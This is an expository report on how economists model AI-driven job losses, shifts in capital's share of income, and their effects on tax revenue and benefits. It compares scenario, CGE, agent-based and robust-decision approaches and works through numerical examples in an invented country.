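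The economists assumed, rather than estimated, that by 2048 AI would raise capital's share of income by 5.5 percentage points, as much as the automation of routine work did between 1980 and 2014. In a second version, AI also makes some workers more valuable, mostly those with middle and high incomes. In a third, firms decide how much AI to adopt as its cost falls by 80 per cent, as much as British robot prices fell over the earlier period.

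| Change | Automation, 1980–2014 | AI, main version | AI also helps some workers | Firms choose how much AI to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | +5.5 points | +5.5 points | +5.5 points | +10.2 points |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wage | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |
| Gini index for wages | +2.05 points | −1.73 points | −0.22 points | −3.91 points |
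| Gini index for wealth | +6.89 points | +7.18 points | +7.16 points | +13.67 points |

AI narrows wage differences because it takes tasks from high earners, but wealth becomes much more unequal because the same people own most of the capital. The effect is largest when firms choose how much AI to adopt, since they save most by replacing expensive workers. The average wage hardly moves in any column, even when output grows by a fifth. A static modeller using only the output forecast might well assume a large pay rise.

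Rockall and colleagues leave out unemployment and changes of occupation. A worker who loses tasks stays in the same job at lower pay, so the main results do not include the cost of unemployment benefits. To stop savings from growing without limit, the model gives every household a 4.5 per cent chance each year of losing all its wealth. The researchers admit this is unrealistic, but use it to represent whatever keeps people from accumulating capital in response to higher returns.

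### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Job losses are central to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic, which sells AI models and has an interest in how people see them, published the paper through its Anthropic Institute. The paper uses a task-based model of the United States up to 2030 and presents its three scenarios as illustrations, without assigning probabilities.

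The production part divides all work into tasks and each task into single instances, such as the review of one contract. The modeller chooses what share of tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks and how much it raises productivity each time. In each instance, AI either helps the worker or replaces them. If it replaces them, the whole wage for that instance passes to capital, even if the employer saves very little. Workers regain some income because people and AI contribute different parts of the same output, which raises the relative price of the tasks that still need people.

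The share of the gain that goes to wages also depends on the supply of capital. The model assumes that investors provide 3 per cent more capital for each 1 per cent rise in the rental price. In the substantial scenario, productivity grows by about 3 per cent and the rental price rises by 4.6 per cent, so wages rise by 1.9 per cent. If the rental price had stayed the same, wages would have risen by 5.5 per cent.

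The job-switching part of the model has two groups of workers. Cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62.4 per cent of Americans in work. AI affects only these occupations. Demand for other workers, such as electricians, grows with the economy, so people have to move from the first group to the second. In normal times, an unemployed person's search outside their own group is 17 per cent as effective as a search within it. Korinek and colleagues chose this figure to match the share of American job-finders who change group, which is one in seven. They assume that it falls to 4 per cent in the extreme scenario.

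In the model, unemployment arises because wages adjust slowly and hiring takes time. If pay in cognitive occupations fell immediately to the level at which employers wanted to keep everyone, nobody would need to lose a job. Instead, pay closes only half of the gap to that level each year, and employers lay off the workers they don't want at the current wage. An equation then calculates monthly hires from the numbers of job seekers and vacancies.

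| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | |
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI work that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results for 2030* | | | |
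| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Unemployment of 11.9 per cent would be higher than the annual peaks after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic. Pay in other occupations rises because those jobs are now in demand and few people can move into them quickly.

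### From totals to households

The extreme scenario gives a household model specific totals to distribute. For every 100 of output without AI, the economy produces 132.4. Workers receive 59.8 of that, or 45.2 per cent, and owners of capital receive the other 72.6. Total labour income is almost the same as the 60 workers would receive without AI, while capital income is about 81 per cent higher than the 40 that owners would receive.

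Owners do not receive all of that income, because some of it replaces worn-out capital. The model assumes that 5 per cent of the capital stock wears out each year, and the stock is 56 per cent larger than it would have been. Replacement takes about 17 of the original 40 and about 27 of the 72.6. The income left for owners, before tax, roughly doubles, from about 23 to about 45. A modeller who raised households' interest and dividends by 81 per cent would understate the increase that the scenario implies. Doubling the amounts in a survey would still miss most of the extra income, because surveys record so little capital income.

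Labour income looks simpler because its total barely changes, but the people who earn it do. Suppose the invented country has the same labour market as the extreme scenario, every household has one adult, and everyone in work would have earned 40,000 euros without AI. For each 100 people in the labour force, the published figures imply the following:

| | Number without AI | Pay (euros) | Number in the extreme scenario | Pay (euros) |
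|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive occupations | 60.0 | 40,000 | 47.1 | 35,400 |
| Other occupations | 36.2 | 40,000 | 41.0 | 53,440 |
| Unemployed | 3.8 | 0 | 11.9 | 0 |

Total pay rises by 0.3 per cent, so a model with one representative household would show almost no change in taxes or benefits. When the tax and benefit rules apply to each person separately, income tax rises by 3 per cent, because fewer people are in work to use the 10,000-euro tax-free allowance. Spending on the benefit more than triples. The state's net revenue falls from about 820,000 to 750,000 euros, or 8.5 per cent. This loss appears only when the macro results are applied to individual households. A tax of 5 per cent on the extra income of capital owners would cover the loss, provided they lived in the country and could not avoid the tax.

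Disposable incomes also diverge. Workers who stay in cognitive jobs have 27,780 euros to spend instead of 31,000, those in other occupations have about 40,400, and the unemployed have 12,000.

The table still doesn't show what happens to each person. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion page to the study, lists criticisms from outside economists who read a draft, including that the model "does not follow individual workers". The model can therefore give only a coarse picture of what losing a job costs. Anthropic did not ask these economists to endorse the study's conclusions.

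In the model, an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, but the displaced Pennsylvanian workers of the 1980s were still earning about 25 per cent less six years later. If a modeller applied that loss to the five people in every 100 who have moved, on balance, into other occupations, total pay would be about 1.7 per cent lower than in the economy-wide model. The modeller would then have to raise everyone else's pay to restore the total, as CBO's long-term model would, or rerun the economy-wide model with the lower figure. Only a rerun would let the evidence of lost earnings affect the economy-wide results.

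### A few uncertain numbers

Critics object that an economy-wide model replaces visible assumptions about jobs and pay with less visible ones about elasticities. The supply of capital is the clearest example. Korinek and his co-authors took their figure of 3 from half the value in an earlier study of long-run wealth, and they reran the extreme scenario with other values. The last two columns here multiply their results for GDP by their income shares:

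| Extra capital when the rental price rises by 1% | GDP | Average wage | Total labour income | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | −17% | +78% |
| 3% (main version) | +32.4% | +9.7% | about 0 | +81% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% | +7% | +82% |
| Unlimited, at the same price | +43.3% | +30.1% | +17% | +82% |

Capital income rises by about four-fifths whatever the elasticity, because owners receive a higher price for capital when it is scarce and own more of it when it is plentiful. Labour income can fall or rise by a sixth, depending on the elasticity. A finance ministry that gets most of its revenue from wages would need to know which, but the main version, in which labour income is unchanged, shows neither possibility.

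A small country such as Ireland can borrow abroad without affecting world interest rates, which would put it close to the bottom row, but only if other countries are not borrowing for the same purpose. In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, Benzell and Ye (2024) simulated automation at ten times its usual pace in a CGE model with 17 world regions. American GDP in 2050 was 71 per cent above its normal path according to their summary and 75 per cent according to their detailed results. World GDP barely changed, because investors moved money out of countries with cheap labour, where firms had less reason to automate, and interest rates rose everywhere. In their preliminary study *Artificial Intelligence and Regional Disparities*, Casas, Christou and colleagues used a regional model and found a similar divide within the European Union. AI improved labour market conditions in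 more developed regions and had a negligible or harmful effect in less developed ones.

The form of the shock can matter as much as the elasticities. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, treated AI as a separate kind of capital and estimated how easily American firms could substitute it for the combination of skilled workers and equipment. The elasticity of substitution was about 0.89, so when AI becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to that combination, firms' relative use of AI rises by 0.89 per cent. A value below 1 means that the two tend to complement each other. When Luduvice and Pinheiro doubled the weight of AI in production, output fell by 1.9 per cent, because firms came to depend on an input they had little of. When they halved the price of AI instead, output rose by about 1 per cent, although both shocks increased the stock of AI capital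 by a similar amount.

Luduvice and Pinheiro find a small loss of output when firms use much more AI, while the Anthropic Institute finds a gain of a third. These results conflict less than they appear to. Luduvice and Pinheiro modelled far smaller shocks, and they estimated their elasticity from a period when AI had a weight of only about 2.4 per cent in production. More capable systems may replace skilled workers more easily. Still, nobody can estimate an elasticity for an economy in which AI does 30 per cent of all tasks. Economists also cannot yet check these models against a completed AI shock, whereas they can check CGE models against past trade deals.

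Supporters answer that nobody can avoid assuming values for these elasticities. A static modeller who holds wages fixed while 7 per cent of jobs disappear also assumes something about how wages and the supply of capital respond, without stating it. In an economy-wide model, critics can change an elasticity and see the effect, as in the table. This reply is weak, however, when a ministry receives a single column of results without such reruns.

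### Markets that clear and people who look alike

A CGE model that assumes full employment would not show the unemployment in the Anthropic scenarios. When Korinek and colleagues let wages adjust freely in the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations fell by 42 per cent and overall unemployment stayed at 3.1 per cent. When wages closed a tenth of the gap each year, pay in those occupations rose by 2.8 per cent compared with no AI, and unemployment reached 15.2 per cent. GDP differed much less, at 36.6 per cent above the path without AI when wages adjusted freely and 29.2 per cent above it when they adjusted slowly.

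The tax-benefit system treats those two labour markets very differently. A worker in the invented country whose pay falls from 40,000 to 23,100 euros costs the state about 5,550 euros, of which 5,100 is lost tax and 450 is benefits, while a worker who loses the job costs it 21,000. An economy-wide model could therefore get GDP almost exactly right and still lead a household model to assign support to the wrong people.

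Economists can build unemployment into these models, as the Anthropic scenarios show, but they must then assume how fast wages fall. The scenarios use a speed of 50 per cent a year, a compromise between evidence that employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff and evidence that new hires' wages move quickly. The model behind them also leaves out the effect of lower spending on employment. When people lose their jobs they spend less, and shops and restaurants may then lay off staff whose jobs AI had not affected. A household model could estimate the drop in spending and feed it back into the economy-wide model, but only if weak demand can reduce employment in that model.

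The complaint about representative households has the best answer, because linking is meant to solve that problem. The modeller still has to choose which households to change. In the Anthropic model, 21.5 per cent of cognitive jobs disappear, but the scenario doesn't specify which ones, so a modeller would need something like the Irish exposure scores to share out the losses. The losses also fall on different workers in the two studies. Cleaners lose jobs in the Irish simulation but belong to the group that gains jobs and pay in the Anthropic model. Health professionals lose no jobs in the Irish simulation, but doctors and nurses belong to the shrinking group in the Anthropic model. A modeller who linked the two without resolving these differences would take jobs from one set of households to match a total that came from another.

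## The case for scenarios instead of forecasts

Most of the models so far depend on estimates from the recent past, such as how strongly people respond to better pay, how soon the unemployed find work and how easily firms replace staff with capital. Sceptics doubt that these estimates would hold under a very large AI shock, or that anyone can put defensible probabilities on the alternatives. They think a ministry should ask how its policies would perform in many different futures instead of asking for a forecast.

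### Why estimated relationships shift

Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the equations in forecasting models summarise decisions people made under particular policies and expectations. When a policy changes, people decide differently and the equations change too. Economists call this the Lucas critique. One of his examples was an investment tax credit, which lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how much such credits raised investment, assuming that firms expected every tax change to last.

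Suppose a machine costs 100 euros. It loses 15 per cent of its value each year, and the firm pays 14 per cent interest, the rates Lucas used. Without a credit, a year's use costs the firm 29 euros. A permanent 10 per cent credit lowers the price of new and used machines alike, so the yearly cost falls by 10 per cent, or 2.90 euros. If the credit lasts only this year, the firm pays 90 euros now and next year owns a used machine worth 85, because new ones cost 100 again. The year's use then costs 17.60 euros, a saving of 11.40.

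The temporary credit therefore gives a firm almost four times as much reason to buy now. Lucas put the ratio at about 4.5 for a credit that lasts one year and returns after an average of five years, since firms then also delay purchases while they wait for it. In the extreme case of a credit that comes and goes every year, the ratio was about 7. He concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". Even a model that predicts next quarter's investment well can therefore misjudge the effect of a new tax policy.

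Estimates of how people look for work can also shift. During the pandemic, the American government added 300 to 600 dollars a week to unemployment benefits, which left most unemployed people with more income than their old jobs had paid. Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2022), in *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, used bank records to measure the effect. Unemployment lasted a little longer, but the response was 80 per cent smaller than a standard model based on pre-pandemic evidence implied. They attribute about half of the difference to the payments being temporary and arriving when few firms were hiring, and the rest to features of the pandemic, such as firms recalling staff they had laid off. This is direct evidence that standard estimates overstate the effect of generous benefits when jobs are scarce, as the rationing models implied.

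Lucas's argument relies on people looking ahead, but in the same study unemployed households behaved as if changes in the payments surprised them, even when they could have seen the changes coming. The critique is therefore a good reason to expect a relationship to shift, but a modeller cannot tell from it how far or in which direction.

An AI shock could change expectations a great deal, since people who think AI has permanently taken over their work have less reason to search for a similar job than people laid off in past recessions. A static model's tax calculations avoid this problem because they involve no behaviour, but the job losses and pay changes that the user enters do not.

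Lucas thought economists could still evaluate policy rules that people know and understand in advance. By that argument, a benefit that automatically lasts longer when unemployment passes 8 per cent would be easier to evaluate than an emergency scheme that parliament invents during the crisis.

### Ranking policies without probabilities

Forecasters can average over possible outcomes only if they can give each one a probability. In *Shaping the next one hundred years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed methods for cases where this is not possible, which they call deep uncertainty. *Embedding Some Benefit-Cost Concepts into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty* (2014) describes these as cases where the people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely the key inputs are. AI's effect on work fits this description.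 Published estimates of American job losses range from about 1 to 7 per cent, economists disagree about whether pay or employment would adjust first, and there is no record of scored forecasts of comparable shocks from which to derive probabilities.

Lempert's approach is robust decision making. An analyst lists the possible policies, the goals and the unknowns, then models every policy under a very large number of combinations of the unknowns. Next, the analyst finds the conditions in which each policy misses its goals, compares the trade-offs and often designs a new policy that avoids the worst failures. Lempert (2016) describes this as working backwards, since the analyst starts with a policy and looks for the futures in which it would fail. According to *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019), the aim is to make better decisions without needing better predictions.

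Suppose AI has displaced 100 clerks in the invented country, each of whom now receives the 12,000-euro benefit. The government is considering two alternatives to its present rules:

- A wage subsidy would pay 4,000 euros a year to anyone in a job paying 15,000, including 50 people who already have one. A clerk who took such a job would cost the state 7,000 euros instead of 12,000.
- Retraining would cost 3,000 euros per clerk. Each clerk who then found a skilled job paying 30,000 would improve the state's finances by 18,000 euros.

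For simplicity, the example assumes that no clerk takes a low-paid job without the subsidy or finds a skilled one without the training. In the first future, only 10 clerks can find low-paid jobs and none can find skilled ones. In the second, 80 can find low-paid jobs. In the third, 10 can find low-paid jobs and 50 can find skilled ones. The table gives the yearly cost to the state in thousands of euros. Regret is how much more a policy costs than the cheapest policy in the same future.

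| Policy | Few jobs | Many low-paid jobs | Many skilled jobs | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Wage subsidy | 1,350 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 750 |
| Retraining | 1,500 | 1,500 | 600 | 500 |

Retraining has the smallest worst-case regret, which can be calculated without estimating how likely each future is. A ministry that wanted the lowest expected cost would prefer retraining to the present rules only if it put the chance of the third future above one in three.

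The analysis also shows that retraining saves money only if at least 17 of the 100 clerks find skilled jobs. Whether they will is a much narrower question than what AI will do to the economy. The government could train 20 clerks first and continue only if more than one in six found skilled work.

The ranking still depends on the choice of measure and the list of futures. If the goal is to spend no more than 1.2 million euros, the present rules meet it in all three futures and each alternative meets it in only one. Without the third future, the largest regret is 150,000 euros for the subsidy, 200,000 for the present rules and 500,000 for retraining, so the subsidy ranks first. Leaving out a future has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and counting successes across futures gives each of them equal weight. *Tough Enough?*, a paper on choosing policies that are good enough across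 many futures, discusses the worry that the appeal of this rule may come from hidden probabilities. Robust decision making still requires these judgements, but it makes them easier to see and change.

In a real study, a household model would estimate the costs and show who gains and loses. A full stress test would vary both the shock, as the Irish grid does, and the tax and benefit rules, as PolicyEngine's proposal does.

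A scenario study could also look for the level of job loss at which taxes no longer cover benefits. In an invented country of 100 workers earning 40,000 euros each, that happens once 43 of them have lost their jobs. Raising the benefit to 15,000 euros lowers the number to 38. A finance minister can use that comparison without knowing how likely either level of job loss is.

### Whether to plan for the extreme case

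Some analysts think mass displacement is too unlikely to influence policy. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, written for the Tax Foundation, an American research group, Muresianu compares the idea that AI will make human labour obsolete to science fiction. Muresianu cites an unemployment rate of 4.4 per cent and high labour force participation among people of prime working age, and doubts that AI is the main reason for the slow market in entry-level office jobs. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, takes a similar view.

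The payroll study found a 13 per cent relative fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations, which gives some reason to disagree about entry-level jobs. In any case, a healthy labour market today is little evidence about the effects of a later shock. Muresianu's argument about revenue also contains a forecast. Muresianu argues that if AI raises productivity, incomes and tax receipts should rise with it, because the labour share of net income has stayed at around 70 per cent since 1940. That follows only if the share stays there, which is the point in dispute.

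People who want ministries to study extreme cases can therefore reply that ignoring them is also a forecast. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026) reports on 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026, in which people from government, business and civil society responded to imagined crises caused by AI. Players in nearly every game warned that job losses could overwhelm existing safety nets. These warnings are not evidence of how likely such a crisis is, because the games began with one. But they suggest that many of the people who would have to respond do not think the present system is ready.

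Muresianu recommends several reforms as worthwhile whatever effects AI has. These include relying more on consumption taxes, removing unemployment insurance rules that discourage hiring, and letting firms deduct more of their training costs. Such reforms are close to what analysts look for in robust decision making, but the claim that they are worthwhile in every case needs testing in the extreme case too.

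If the invented country replaced its income tax with a consumption tax that took 22.5 per cent of everything households spend, a worker on 40,000 euros who saved nothing would still pay 9,000. A lost job would cost the state 18,300 euros instead of 21,000, because unemployed people would also pay the tax. But their 12,000-euro benefit would buy only 9,300 euros' worth of goods before tax. If parliament raised the benefit to make up the difference, a lost job would cost 21,000 again, so the reform would reduce this cost only by making unemployed people poorer.

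### Simulating firms and workers one by one

Some economists would generate the scenarios with agent-based models. These keep Orcutt's idea of simulating individual people and firms, and add interaction between them. Richiardi defines them by three features: many different agents interact, no central mechanism coordinates them, and the modeller finds totals by adding up what they do. The modeller writes rules for how firms hire and how workers search, instead of solving for a wage that clears the market. The modeller then runs the program many times with different random numbers and observes the resulting unemployment.

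*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. It has 300 human job seekers and 25 firms, which start with eight positions each. People find vacancies slowly and by chance, while each AI system without a position applies to five firms in every period. Firms hire the cheapest suitable applicant and choose a person if the costs are equal. They open new positions when they expect to profit from them. A firm replaces a worker with AI if the saving over 12 periods is greater than the cost of dismissal. If the human wage is 1 and dismissal costs 2, a firm replaces the worker with AI that costs 0.7, which saves 3.6, but not with AI that costs 0.9, which saves 1.2.

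Fofanah ran each version 30 times with AI and 30 times without:

| Cost of AI, as a share of the human wage | Rise in unemployment (percentage points) | Fall in number of people employed | Dismissals per run | Positions with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 | 12.2 | 22 | 312 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 20.9 | 22 | 297 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 22.4 | 0 | 290 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 27.7 | 0 | 277 |

Unemployment rises most when AI costs the same as people, even though no firm then dismisses anyone. Cheap AI encourages firms to expand, and people get some of the new positions. When AI offers no saving, firms expand less, but AI systems still fill many of the vacancies because they apply immediately and in every period, and they end up with 38 per cent of the jobs. The result hardly changes when each AI system applies to only one firm per period. People face what amounts to a hiring freeze, which static simulations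 capture poorly.

How strongly sales respond to price matters even more. With AI at 70 per cent of the human wage, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points if a 1 per cent cut in a firm's price raises its sales by 1.5 per cent. If the same cut raises sales by 8 per cent, firms can sell much more output and need people as well as AI, so unemployment rises by 0.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

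The mechanism is plausible, but the sizes of the effects come from rules that Fofanah chose rather than estimated. Wages never change, so people cannot accept lower pay to compete with AI, and the supply of AI applicants is practically unlimited. If firms cannot open or close positions, unemployment rises by 23.7 points instead of 4.1. The confidence interval for the equal-cost case, 8.6 to 9.9 points, covers only random differences between runs, as in the Irish study.

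The second simulation, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), covers a whole economy with 2,000 households over 600 periods and repeats each experiment 10 to 12 times. Its accounts must balance, so every payment by one sector is income for another. Wossnig fixes the automation schedule in advance, but wealth inequality emerges from the simulation because some households earn higher returns than others for long periods. The Gini index for wealth ends at 0.44 when the spread of returns is small and 0.75 when it is large.

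Unemployment, by contrast, depends on an assumption. The program first works out output and total wages, then counts a set share of the labour displaced by automation, after allowing for new tasks, as people without jobs. Wossnig sets this share at 30 per cent and tests values from 10 to 50 per cent, a range that changes unemployment by more than 20 percentage points but leaves output the same. Unemployment ends between 10 and 20 per cent with moderate settings and approaches half the workforce with no new tasks and a high share. Wossnig identifies the share as the setting with the least evidence behind it and reports the results as ranges. Wossnig acknowledges that the Lucas critique applies to this model too, because its agents follow mostly fixed rules when policy changes.

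A simulation with invented rules can still show that something is possible. In Fofanah's results, AI displaces people without being cheaper than them. Such a simulation can also show which unknown to measure first, such as how much sales grow when prices fall. Some comparisons may hold across every plausible setting. For example, Wossnig's ranking of taxes by how much of AI companies' profits they reach stayed the same when the assumed profit margin varied from 10 to 40 per cent. None of this justifies quoting a particular unemployment rate, or treating an outcome as likely because many runs produced it. A simulated unemployment rate can serve as one case in a stress test of a household model, where at least the tax and benefit rules are real.

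Some researchers now replace written rules with a language model that plays the part of a person. In *What can LLMs tell us about the ETI?*, DeBacker and Ghenis (2026) described imaginary taxpayers to two OpenAI models and asked how their taxable income would change if their tax rate rose or fell by five points. GPT-4o's answers implied an average elasticity of taxable income of 0.364, within the 0.25 to 0.40 range found in research on real taxpayers, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini's answers implied 1.280. DeBacker and Ghenis stress that the answers do not measure how people behave. The models may have learned the published estimates from their training text, so the agreement is weak evidence.

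*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to make career decisions for 1,000 simulated Chinese workers, and the wage gap widened across 30 runs. But fixed rules gave workers in jobs highly exposed to AI a 54 per cent chance of changing occupation or leaving work, and cut the pay of those who stayed by a quarter, so the language models' choices explain only part of the result.

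## Capital income, company profits and the assumption of unchanged law

Whichever method a ministry chooses, its modellers have to assume where the money goes when employers stop paying it as wages. Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025), in *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, warn that generative AI may raise the returns to capital relative to labour. Much of the extra capital income would go to very rich people, stay inside companies, add to the value of shares that their owners don't sell, or leave the country, and household data cover all of these poorly.

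Suppose an employer in the invented country replaces a worker on 40,000 euros with an AI service that costs 30,000 a year. The lost job costs the state 21,000 euros before it collects any tax on the new profits. If it taxes profits at 20 per cent, its final loss depends on who supplies the service and what the supplier does with the money:

| Where the 40,000 euros goes | Extra profit tax that year | State's net loss |
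|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to the employer's profit, 30,000 to a domestic AI company's profit | 8,000 | 13,000 |
| 10,000 to the employer's profit, 30,000 to a foreign AI company | 2,000 | 19,000 |
| 10,000 to the employer's profit, 30,000 to a domestic AI company that spends it all on new equipment and deducts the cost | 2,000 | 19,000 |
| All of it to customers, because AI is almost free and competition forces prices down | 0 | 21,000 |

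In every row, a household survey would show only one more person without earnings. A static model would also leave out the customers' gain in the last row, because it holds prices fixed.

Researchers at Brookings, a Washington research organisation, use a larger version of the third row to stress-test the tax system. They imagine AI companies that run themselves and reinvest most of their surplus in data centres and power plants, leaving little taxable profit. As for foreign suppliers, a concentration of profits in a few highly automated multinationals could reduce corporate tax revenue outside the countries that lead in AI, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. Ireland currently benefits from the opposite arrangement, since much of its corporation tax comes from foreign-owned companies whose shareholders would not appear in an Irish survey.

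### What household data miss

If rich people were as willing to take part as everyone else, a survey of 4,000 households would include about 40 from the richest 1 per cent and only about four from the richest 0.1 per cent. In practice, rich people are harder to reach and more likely to refuse. Capital income is so concentrated that a few missing families can account for a large part of the total. People who do take part also tend to report wages more accurately than interest and dividends.

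Other capital income does not reach households in the year that a company earns it. If a company makes a profit of 100, pays 20 in tax and 30 in dividends and keeps 50, the national accounts count all 100 as capital income, but a perfect household survey would record only 30. The 50 should make the shares more valuable, and an opinion article in Fortune (2026) notes that this gain becomes taxable if investors sell. Some never do, and under an American rule called step-up in basis, people who inherit their shares owe no income tax on gains from before the owner's death. Even when investors do sell, the delay reduces the value of the tax. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, a payment of 6,400 euros in 20 years is worth about 2,900 today.

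Together, these gaps can leave most of owners' income out of a household survey. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, owners' income after replacing worn-out capital rises from about 23 to about 45, where output without AI is 100. Suppose that, of the original 23, companies pay 3 in tax and keep 8, foreign owners receive 4, and resident households receive 8. If the survey records half of what resident households receive, it contains 4 of the 23. Doubling every recorded amount then adds 4 to household incomes, although owners have gained about 22. The Irish study scaled recorded amounts in this way, applying a single rise in the return on savings to everyone.

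A uniform rise also ignores differences between assets. AI could multiply the profits of one company and bankrupt its competitor, so a household's gain depends on which shares it owns. Part of capital income in the national accounts is the rent that homeowners save by living in their own homes. Most countries don't tax it, and there is no obvious reason why AI would double it.

### Repairs and their limits

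The first remedy is to use tax records, as the official American models do. Tax records cover the rich much better than surveys do, because people with high incomes usually have to file a return. But a return shows taxable income, so it leaves out profits that a company keeps and gains on shares that the owner has not sold. Where banks deduct tax on interest before paying it, the interest may be missing too. A person who sells a family firm looks extremely rich for one year, which makes that year a poor starting point for a projection.

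When modellers have only summary tax tables, they often replace the top of the survey with a Pareto distribution, a curve that fits high incomes well. If the top group begins at an income of *m*, the share of that group with an income above *y* is *(m/y)^a*, and the group's average income is:

*average = m × a / (a − 1)*

If the top 1 per cent begins at 200,000 euros, its average income is 400,000 euros with a Pareto coefficient *a* of 2 and 600,000 euros with an *a* of 1.5. A modest error in *a* can therefore change the estimate of the group's total income by half. An AI shock that concentrated profits in fewer hands would lower *a*, but past tax records cannot be used to estimate by how much.

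Statistical matching adds wealth data to surveys that describe work and benefits in detail but include little about wealth. For each household, the modeller finds a similar one in a wealth survey and copies its assets. The method assumes that, among households that look alike on the questions used for matching, wealth is unrelated to their other characteristics. This assumption is risky when simulating AI shocks. Suppose software developers and hospital doctors are equally numerous and both earn 80,000 euros, but the developers own shares worth 50,000 on average and the doctors 10,000. If the modeller matches on income and age alone, both groups end up with about 30,000. A simulation that raises share prices by half and cuts developers' pay would then show developers gaining an average of 15,000 euros on their shares instead of 25,000. Rockall and colleagues avoided this problem because the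 British survey they used records both occupation and wealth.

The most ambitious fix is to build distributional national accounts, which divide all of national income among the population. Economists assign the profits that companies keep to shareholders in proportion to their holdings, and also allocate pension fund income and unreported income to households. Household incomes then add up to the national total, so a modeller can apply the new labour and capital shares from an economy-wide model without losing most of the capital income.

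Much of the result depends on the rules for dividing income that nobody observes directly. American economists who start from much the same tax returns disagree about how far the top 1 per cent's share has risen since 1980, partly because they assign unreported income to different people. The accounts also credit shareholders with money they cannot spend, which a tax-benefit model has to keep separate from disposable income, because a family does not lose a means-tested benefit when a company its pension fund invests in retains its profits. The rules also assign new profits to today's owners, but the gains from AI may go to founders, employees and early investors in companies that few households own.

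### The same growth at two tax rates

A government may collect less of the new income even when the data are perfect. Suppose a country taxes labour income at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent. Revenue is then:

*R = 0.30 × labour income + 0.15 × capital income*

With the factor incomes implied by the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the calculation gives:

| | Labour income | Capital income | GDP | Revenue | Revenue as a share of GDP |
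|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 | 40 | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| Extreme scenario | 59.8 | 72.6 | 132.4 | 28.8 | 21.8% |
| Same growth, shares of income fixed | 79.4 | 53.0 | 132.4 | 31.8 | 24% |
| Extreme scenario, extra capital income escapes tax | 59.8 | 72.6 | 132.4 | 23.9 | 18.1% |

In the scenario, GDP rises by a third but revenue rises by only a fifth. The state collects 3 less than it would have if the labour and capital shares had stayed fixed. Revenue as a share of GDP falls by the gap between the labour and capital tax rates multiplied by the fall in the labour share, which is 15 per cent of 14.8 points, or about 2.2 points. To keep revenue at 24 per cent of GDP, the state would have to tax capital income at about 19 per cent. If the extra capital income were untaxed, revenue would not grow.

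The supply of capital affects the amount of revenue more than it affects revenue's share of GDP. Based on figures from the reruns of the extreme scenario, revenue is about 25.6 if capital is scarce and 32.0 if investors supply an unlimited amount at the old price, but in both cases it is between 21 and 22.5 per cent of GDP.

The 15 per cent stands for an average that is hard to measure. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* gives the top American rates as 37 per cent on wages, 21 per cent on company profits and 23.8 per cent on long-term capital gains. If investors received all of a company's after-tax profit and paid 23.8 per cent on it, the total tax would be about 40 per cent, more than the top rate on wages. The real rate is lower because companies keep profits, investors delay selling, and retirement accounts and charitable endowments hold many of the shares. If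 only a quarter of after-tax profit were ever taxed again, the combined rate would be about 26 per cent. A modeller therefore needs to know who owns the shares as well as the tax law.

### Two estimates of American revenue

In July 2026, John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, applied current American tax law to different AI futures, concentrating on economic growth, the fall in the labour share and changes in inequality among wage earners. In their rapid scenario, GDP grows by 3.3 per cent a year and federal revenue in 2030 is up to 216 billion dollars (3.3 per cent) above CBO's baseline. According to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, the gain would be roughly twice as large if the labour and capital shares stayed at their 2026 levels. The shift to capital therefore reduces revenue by about as much as the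 net gain. In the two-rate example, the shift removes 3 of a possible 7.8.

Axios reports that the slow-growth scenario hardly changes revenue. Even in the rapid-growth scenario, the extra revenue covers only about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that CBO expects for 2030. Changes in wage inequality could raise or lower the estimate, because high earners pay higher tax rates. If AI replaced mainly well-paid work, as in the British study by Rockall and colleagues, wage inequality would narrow and reduce revenue further.

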